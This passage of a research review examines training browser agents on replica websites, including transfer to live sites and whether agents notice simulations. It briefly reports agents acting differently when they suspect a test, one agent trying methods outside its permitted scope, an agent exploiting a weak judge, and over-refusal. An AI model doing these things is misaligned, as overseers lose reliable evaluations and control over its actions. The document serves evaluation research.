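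The verifiers may have rejected valid solutions, or the judging agent may have missed errors, and *WebHarbor* warns that both can happen. If most of the disputed attempts were valid, the strongest models already score close to the maximum, and the test can do little more to distinguish them. Even then, GPT-6 Astra might not complete 95% of such tasks on live websites, where a payment can fail or a page can change during a task.

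### Do agents notice that a site is fake?

According to Europa Press, Google made the sites in Mirror Dimension realistic because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently. During training, an agent that believes a purchase is imaginary has no reason to check the price. Another might be careful because it thinks someone is testing it, then be less careful on a live website. In both cases, training would reinforce behaviour on sites that look fake without showing how the agent behaves when it believes a site is real.

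The evidence on whether agents notice that they are in a simulation comes mostly from agents other than browser agents. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents act on behalf of employees in a simulated workplace. Of 350 agents using openly available models, 222 voiced no suspicion and 90 suspected an evaluation. The other 38 treated their surroundings as simulated but did not suspect an evaluation, and 30 of those used GLM models and had noticed the simulated clock. A replica whose clock is fixed to make tasks repeatable could give browser agents a similar clue.

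Researchers can remove clues that an environment is simulated, but they can't easily confirm that agents then believe it is real. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents used placeholder names and timestamps that started at zero to work out that they were in a simulation. After the researchers corrected both, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three of the agents' reports across 672 episodes, and none of those three agents claimed to be in one. The researchers caution that the agents may still not have believed their surroundings were real.

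A website's address can also affect how agents behave. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, found that some coding agents would attack a website at a local address but refused when the same site had a well-known public address. Many replicas also run at local addresses, though the study covered hacking tasks rather than shopping.

Buttons that do nothing are the easiest clue that a site is a replica to remove. *WebForge* (2026), a system that generates websites for testing browser agents, requires every navigation element to lead to a real page, and *WebHarbor* requires every visible filter and form to work.

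The instructions can still reveal that a site is a replica. Those for some of *WebHarbor*'s tasks refer to a "demo account", "simulated" offers for a car or "this local Compass environment". The sample accounts also have email addresses ending in `test.com`. An agent can conclude from this wording that the site is fake even if every button works, and better graphics wouldn't prevent that.

### Rebuilding, varying and breaking replicas

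Researchers can make replicas more like live websites, but most improvements make experiments harder to repeat, so some part of the experiment has to stay fixed.

#### Rebuilding on a schedule

Only rebuilding a replica brings it fully up to date with the live site, and automation has made this affordable. Xie and colleagues recorded an average cost of $2.63 per site. At that rate, rebuilding 153 sites would cost about $400, or $4,800 a year if done monthly. The real cost would be higher, because the average is incomplete and excludes the human review that *WebHarbor* relies on.

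A rebuilt site can have different products, prices and page layouts, so old reference answers may be wrong and new scores may not be comparable with old ones. Researchers can number and save every build, train on the newest and keep testing on an older one. When they replace the test version, they can run several agents on both the old and new versions to measure how much of a change in score comes from the site.

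#### Varying layouts and data

An agent can't rely on a button's position if that position keeps changing. Kar and colleagues drew from 1,160 website categories and 961 visual styles to generate websites. They found that without this variety, the sites converged on a narrow range of looks and content.

Varying the replica makes the agent depend less on details that the replica may have got wrong, including some that will change later. It doesn't make the replica more accurate, and the agent still can't learn about a function that every version lacks.

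Varying a replica's layout and data is easy to combine with repeatable training. For each task, the software can choose a layout and a set of data at random, record the random seed, and give every rollout in a GRPO group the same version. The version then varies only from group to group. The software also has to recalculate the reference answers, since a change in prices can change the answer to a task such as finding the cheapest kettle.

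#### Adding faults

Researchers can also add slow pages, failed payments, sold-out products and fraudulent advertisements. This is the most direct way to teach an agent to recover from problems, but random faults can spoil the comparison between rollouts. Suppose each of eight equally good rollouts has a 10% chance of meeting a fault that nobody could overcome. The chance that their rewards differ only because of luck is:

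$$1 - 0.9^8 - 0.1^8 \approx 0.57$$

More than half of such groups would reward or punish the agent for luck. The researcher can avoid this by giving every rollout the same fault and making sure a sensible agent can recover from it. It's better to trigger the fault on an action, such as the first attempt to pay, than at a fixed time or step, because agents reach the checkout at different times.

Realistic delays would use up the time that local hosting saves. At 1.5 seconds per action, a 20-step episode includes 30 seconds of waiting, compared with 1 to 3 seconds on Kar and colleagues' sites. The software could instead show the agent a half-loaded page, then the finished page after its next action. This would teach the agent to wait without adding much real delay.

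Wu and colleagues also included 53 legitimate websites, built in the same way as the scam sites, to detect agents that refuse everything. A one-sentence warning about fraud made agents less likely to fall for scams, but also less likely to complete tasks on the legitimate sites.

Faults can also make an agent suspect that it is being tested, which Google is trying to avoid. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study of agents given impossible tasks, describes an agent that took a broken component as a sign of a test and then tried methods outside its permitted scope. Live websites break too, so an agent with this habit could mistake a real fault for a test. Removing every fault from a replica would hide the habit during training. Researchers would have a chance to notice and correct it if the replica included some faults that look like ordinary website errors.

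## Do agents trained on replicas perform well on live websites?

Several studies have found that training on replicas raises an agent's success rate on live websites. In the closest comparison with live training, a model trained on replicas scored higher than one trained on real sites. But the live tests mostly involve looking things up, so they provide little evidence about how well agents handle purchases, deletions and other actions with lasting effects.

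### Two models from the same checkpoint

Yang and colleagues first taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model the basics of web browsing from demonstrations. They then trained the resulting checkpoint further by reinforcement learning on live websites. *WebHarbor* started from the same checkpoint but trained it on replicas. Both used the same version of GRPO, the same browser tools and the same GPT-4.1 judge for the reward.

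According to *WebHarbor*, the live-trained model was trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 websites, and the replica-trained model on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas. The table shows the share of test tasks that each version completed.

| Test | Where the test runs | Checkpoint | Live-trained | Replica-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Live websites | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
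| WebArena (226 tasks) | Replicas | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebHarbor's test set (306 tasks) | Replicas | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

Both kinds of training greatly improved the checkpoint on live websites. On the two replica tests, live training made it worse, and replica training improved it only slightly. The WebArena percentages correspond to 59 tasks for the checkpoint, 46 for the live-trained model and 65 for the replica-trained one. The live-trained model's decline from the checkpoint therefore accounts for 13 of the 19 tasks between the two trained models. On WebHarbor's test set, the replica-trained model is only about three tasks ahead of the checkpoint.

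The live-trained model may have declined because it learned to finish quickly. Yang and colleagues limited its training episodes to 15 steps at first and 30 later, and the average number of steps fell from 14.0 to 8.9 during training. The replica-trained model could take up to 50 steps in training, the same limit as in the WebArena test. A habit of stopping early would do more harm on long tasks. The live-trained model also trained on few tasks that required a login or a lasting change, so it may have lost skills it wasn't using.

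### Which tasks improved most

*WebHarbor* used GPT-4.1 to sort the test tasks by the abilities they require. On its own test set, the replica-trained model beat the live-trained one by 13.3 percentage points on tasks with a login, 12.6 on tasks spread over several pages and 10.8 on tasks that change the site's state. On WebArena, it led by 21.4 points on transactions and 10.5 on state-changing tasks.

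The pattern makes sense because replicas provide these kinds of task and live training mostly leaves them out. But each lead is measured against the live-trained model, which had fallen below the checkpoint on both tests, so part of the lead comes from that model getting worse.

A second version of the WebArena test measures login skills more directly. Agents start signed out and have to log in with a password given in the instruction. The checkpoint's score drops from 26.1% to 21.2%, while the replica-trained model's drops from 28.8% to 26.1%, so the replica-trained model's lead grows from 2.7 to 4.9 points.

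The results for individual sites are less consistent. On the forum, the replica-trained model solved 7 of 26 tasks when it was already signed in but only 1 when it had to sign in. On GitLab, it solved 14 of 56 tasks when it was already signed in and 17 when it had to sign in. Having to sign in shouldn't make a task easier, so a difference of three tasks on one site is probably due to chance.

The most reliable result from live websites comes from the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that ran without access problems for the checkpoint and both trained models. On the 128 of these tasks that involved finding information, the replica-trained model beat the checkpoint by 15.1 points, or about 19 tasks. The other 11 tasks are too few to show whether the improvement on tasks that involve logging in or making lasting changes also carries over to live websites.

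### Did replicas really beat live training?

The replica-trained model leads the live-trained one by 7.1 points on WebVoyager and 3.4 points on Online-Mind2Web. Differences in how the two teams ran their tests could account for all of both leads.

#### Excluded trials

*WebHarbor* took the live-trained model's scores on the two live benchmarks from Yang and colleagues, whose official scores came from runs with the CAPTCHA-solving browser service and counted every task. For its own model, the *WebHarbor* team left out invalid trials, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. If a share *u* of the trials is invalid, counting them as failures would give:

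$$p_{\text{all}} = p_{\text{valid}} \times (1 - u)$$

The lead on WebVoyager would disappear if 8.7% of the trials were invalid, and the lead on Online-Mind2Web would disappear if 4.8% were. The actual share of invalid trials on Online-Mind2Web was probably much higher. In *WebHarbor*'s analysis, 161 of the 300 tasks failed to run properly for at least one of three models, so an average of at least 54 tasks (18%) must have failed to run properly per model.

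Counting all of these as failures would be unfair in the other direction, because many might have succeeded with a CAPTCHA-solving service. A fair test would run both models through the same browser service in the same week and score them on the same tasks.

The two teams' versions of WebVoyager also differ. Yang and colleagues used 595 tasks, after removing impossible ones and updating old dates, with GPT-4o as the judge. *WebHarbor* describes the full set of 643 tasks and used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

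#### Different tasks and episode lengths

The two models also trained on different tasks. The live-trained model had about 3 tasks per site and the replica-trained model had about 19, far more of which involved logging in or making lasting changes. If the replica-trained model really is better, the choice of tasks could be the cause. Training on live websites might have worked just as well if agents could have safely practised the same tasks there.

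The step limits could matter as much as the websites. When Yang and colleagues trained a version of their model with a 30-step limit throughout, it scored 66.7% on WebVoyager, compared with 74.1% for the version whose limit rose from 15 to 30 during training. This 7.4-point difference is slightly larger than the replica-trained model's lead. Nobody has reported how the live-trained model performs with the 50-step limit that *WebHarbor* used.

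The evidence also comes from only one replica-trained model. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of chance, so a second run from the same checkpoint might score a few points higher or lower. *WebHarbor* says its team couldn't afford to train other models or sizes.

#### Familiar websites

An agent might do well on a live website because it has practised on a copy of that site. *WebHarbor* kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training to prevent this. Both trained models started from a checkpoint that may have seen some of those sites, since its demonstrations came from a task set called PAE-WebVoyager, but any such exposure is common to both models.

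Online-Mind2Web is a weaker test of how the agent handles unfamiliar sites. All 123 training replicas copy sites from that benchmark, which covers 147 sites by *WebHarbor*'s count. The team didn't train the agent on the benchmark's tasks, but the agent could still have learned where to find the copied sites' menus and filters. The live-trained model may have had a similar advantage, because Yang and colleagues removed overlapping tasks from its training set but may not have removed overlapping sites.

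Familiarity probably isn't the main reason for the replica-trained model's scores, since its lead was larger on WebVoyager. The comparison suggests that training on replicas can prepare a small model to find information on live websites about as well as live training can, but it doesn't show that replicas are better.

### Other tests on live websites

Two other projects tested their models on live websites before and after training. They used different base models and methods, so their results help show whether the improvement depends on WebHarbor's setup.

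| Training sites | Model | Live test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepShop (shopping tasks) | 24.1% | 34.2% |
| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8% | 33.5% |
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 unblocked tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| VeriEnv | Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 unblocked tasks | 11.4% | 24.6% |

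Kar and colleagues trained their model in two stages. It first imitated 51,700 successful rollouts from a larger model, then went through reinforcement learning on replicas. The imitation stage alone raised its score on Online-Mind2Web, so the figures in the table overstate what the replicas contributed. But models trained with reinforcement learning alone also beat the untrained models at all three sizes tested (two, four and eight billion parameters), so the benefit is unlikely to be specific to one model.

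In their results, most of the improvement seems to transfer to live websites. On generated websites that the model hadn't seen, its success rate rose by 13.7 points, from 56.9% to 70.6%. Across the three live tests, its average success rate rose by 10.8 points, from 24.8% to 35.6%. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ.

Chae and colleagues used a simpler method. They collected rollouts on 97 replicas, kept those that passed the automatic checks and trained the model to imitate them. They excluded any site that also appeared in a benchmark's test set, so familiarity with the test sites is less of a concern than in *WebHarbor*. They removed blocked tasks before testing and tested every model on the same 220 tasks. After training, the Qwen model completed 45 tasks, up from 29, and the Llama model completed 54, up from 25.

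The Llama model scored almost as well after training on ADP, a large collection of existing agent demonstrations, as it did after training on replicas (24.1% versus 24.6%). Chae and colleagues suspect that ADP had an advantage because it includes data similar to the test. Training on replicas helped both models, whereas training on ADP lowered the Qwen model's score.

All the models in these live tests are small, with at most eight billion parameters. A model that already handles most websites well has fewer mistakes to correct, so the same training might improve it much less.

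### Tests on other replicas

Testing a model on replicas that another team built shows whether it has learned more than the quirks of its training sites, but not how it handles CAPTCHAs, changing pages or other features that replicas leave out.

| Training sites | Model | Test on other replicas | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | REAL | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena-Verified | 16.4% | 29.7% |
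| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| VeriEnv | Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Xie and colleagues trained their model by imitation on 5,856 rollouts from WebAnything's replicas. Its gain of 9.9 points on REAL corresponds to nine more tasks out of 91. They excluded 11 tasks where the infrastructure failed, but they also report a gain of 8.8 points with those tasks included. Unlike in the *WebHarbor* comparison, readers can see that the exclusions made little difference.

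The overall gain of 13.3 points on WebArena-Verified was very uneven across types of task. Success rose from 10.5% to 42.0% on tasks that change data and from 22.2% to 40.7% on navigation tasks, but fell from 20.8% to 12.0% on tasks that retrieve information. Formatting may explain much of that fall, because the benchmark rejects correct answers that aren't in the required form. When Xie and colleagues ignored the format, the trained model scored 32.3% on retrieval. The untrained model might also have scored higher under more lenient scoring, so this doesn't show that retrieval improved.

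Wang and colleagues trained two much larger models on CUA-Gym's tasks, which cover both web and desktop applications. Their main test was OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, where the models improved by 7.6 and 10.4 points. The gains on WebArena were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.0 points. The largest training runs used only one random seed each, so the gain of 2.0 points could easily be due to chance.

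*Mage-VL-Cowork* also reports a strong result on OSWorld-Verified. Its four-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% after learning to use graphical interfaces, 55.8% after learning to combine them with terminal commands, and 66.0% after reinforcement learning. Some of its training tasks used replicas that extend WebHarbor, but many others were desktop tasks, so the score doesn't measure how much the replicas helped or whether the model does better on live websites.

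### What makes training transfer?

Many of an agent's mistakes on live websites have little to do with a particular site. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failures. Apart from access problems, 27 came from poor reasoning or missing knowledge. In a typical case, the agent was looking for a product with several required features and forgot one. Another 13 came from clicking the wrong element or misreading the page, and the last 9 from unclear tasks or scoring errors.

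An agent can practise keeping track of requirements on any shop with enough products. Kar and colleagues also found that their model became only slightly better at locating buttons and other elements in screenshots, from 94.0% to 94.5% on one test, so its improvement on live websites must come mainly from better decisions about what to do next.

#### Number of websites

More training sites seem to help. When Chae and colleagues increased the number of replicas, their models generally improved on both WebArena and the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. But adding sites also added tasks, so the improvement could have come from either or both.

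Wang and colleagues did separate them, by training three versions of a model on different amounts of data:

| Applications | Rollouts per application | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Increasing the number of applications from 10 to 80, with the same total number of rollouts, improved performance on OSWorld-Verified modestly. Doubling the number of rollouts improved it much more. The team concludes that more data can't replace more applications, but it didn't test 6,000 rollouts from only 10 applications, the comparison needed to support this conclusion.

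The *WebHarbor* comparison also suggests that the number of sites isn't decisive, since training on 123 replicas produced a model at least roughly as good as training on 704 live sites did.

#### Realism

Kar and colleagues compared training agents on recordings of real websites with training them on invented websites. Although the recordings look exactly like live websites, agents trained on the invented sites scored higher on Online-Mind2Web (39.2% against 35.3%) and WebTailBench (33.5% against 30.2%). Agents trained on the recordings scored slightly higher on DeepShop (35.8% against 34.2%). Training on both didn't improve results further.

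Transfer evidently doesn't require realistic pages. This doesn't show that realism has no value, because the invented sites had other advantages, such as working carts. The researchers also designed the sites around skills they identified by watching a model attempt Online-Mind2Web tasks, so the training was partly tailored to that test.

Xie and colleagues found some evidence that agents may perform better when trained on replicas that look more like the original sites. They trained the same model separately on similar numbers of rollouts from WebAnything, WebHarbor and VeriEnv, then tested each version on Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks. The average task score was 11.7% with WebAnything, 7.8% with WebHarbor and 7.5% with VeriEnv. In the team's earlier comparison, WebAnything's pages looked closer to the originals than WebHarbor's. But the three sets of rollouts also differed in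 their tasks and in how many training examples they produced, and the best model fully solved only one of 189 tasks.

#### Logins and lasting changes

Practicing tasks that require logins or make lasting changes probably helps agents with similar tasks. *WebHarbor*'s largest leads were on such tasks, and the WebAnything model improved most on tasks that change data. But all of this evidence comes from tests on replicas, and none of these projects trained a second model without those tasks for comparison.

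Such practice at least doesn't seem to harm an agent's ability to find information, since the replica-trained model had plenty of it and still improved on the live tasks that only required finding information.

#### Quality of the verifier

An agent can learn useful skills from a verifier that makes some mistakes. VeriEnv's automatic checks were right 76% of the time, and Kar and colleagues used a language-model judge that agreed with people 88% of the time. Both projects still produced agents that performed better on live websites. The weaker judge in *OpenWebRL* did not, and the agent learned to exploit its errors.

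Chae and colleagues compared their program-based checks with PAE, an earlier method in which a model invents tasks and a vision-language model judges the results. When they trained agents repeatedly for a single site, the agents trained with program-based checks improved more. PAE's tasks were also vaguer, and some had several reasonable answers, so better tasks may explain part of the difference.

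The verifiers' results didn't affect the reward in *WebHarbor*, so its result isn't evidence that checking the database improves training. It is unknown whether the same model would have learned more if the reward had used the verifiers.

The training method can matter too. When Yang and colleagues had their live agent imitate its own successful rollouts during training, its success rate on live tasks fell steadily below 30%, while GRPO raised it above 50%. Chae and colleagues, however, got good results from imitating successful rollouts on replicas. The final scores of two projects are therefore weak evidence of whose replicas are better unless the training methods also match.

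### Does careful behaviour transfer?

All the transfer results above measure how many tasks an agent completes. They don't show whether an agent that learned on a replica to check a project's name before deleting it would do the same on a live website. Success on the live tests is poor evidence of such caution, because tasks such as looking up a baggage allowance give an agent few opportunities to do damage.

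WebHarbor's own test set comes closest to measuring how careful agents are, although it runs on replicas. Its verifiers reject an episode if the agent changed any record the task didn't require it to change. By this measure, the replica-trained model scored 30.0%, barely above the checkpoint's 29.1%. A judging agent that reviewed the same episodes found a larger improvement, from 35.5% to 41.5%.

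The gap between the two measures grew from 6.4 to 11.5 points during training. As with GPT-6 Astra's scores, the pass rates alone don't show whether the verifiers or the judging agent were right about the disputed episodes.

The training reward did little to discourage side effects. The GPT-4.1 judge couldn't inspect the database, so it could easily miss a deleted record that didn't appear in its screenshots. *WebHarbor* warns that a strong score on its replicas doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on live websites.

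Other projects have similar gaps in their checks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CUA-Gym's rewards can miss damage that an agent later reverses. VeriEnv's checking programs use an interface that leaves out payments, so they cannot directly confirm that an agent paid the right amount.

On replicas, an agent may also learn habits that are riskier on live websites. During reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' smaller model began sending several actions at once without looking at the screen between them, which shortened its rollouts by 33% to 45%. The team inspected the results and found that the model did this for predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format. It still stopped to look when the outcome depended on a network response or a dialog it had to read.

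That distinction is sensible, but the model learned it on applications that don't reproduce network delays or rare server errors. On a live website, a click whose result was always predictable in training may instead open a login page or a consent notice, and the agent would then carry out its remaining actions on the wrong page. Yang and colleagues found in their own study of failures on live websites that clicking errors were more likely when an agent carried out several actions before looking at the screen again.
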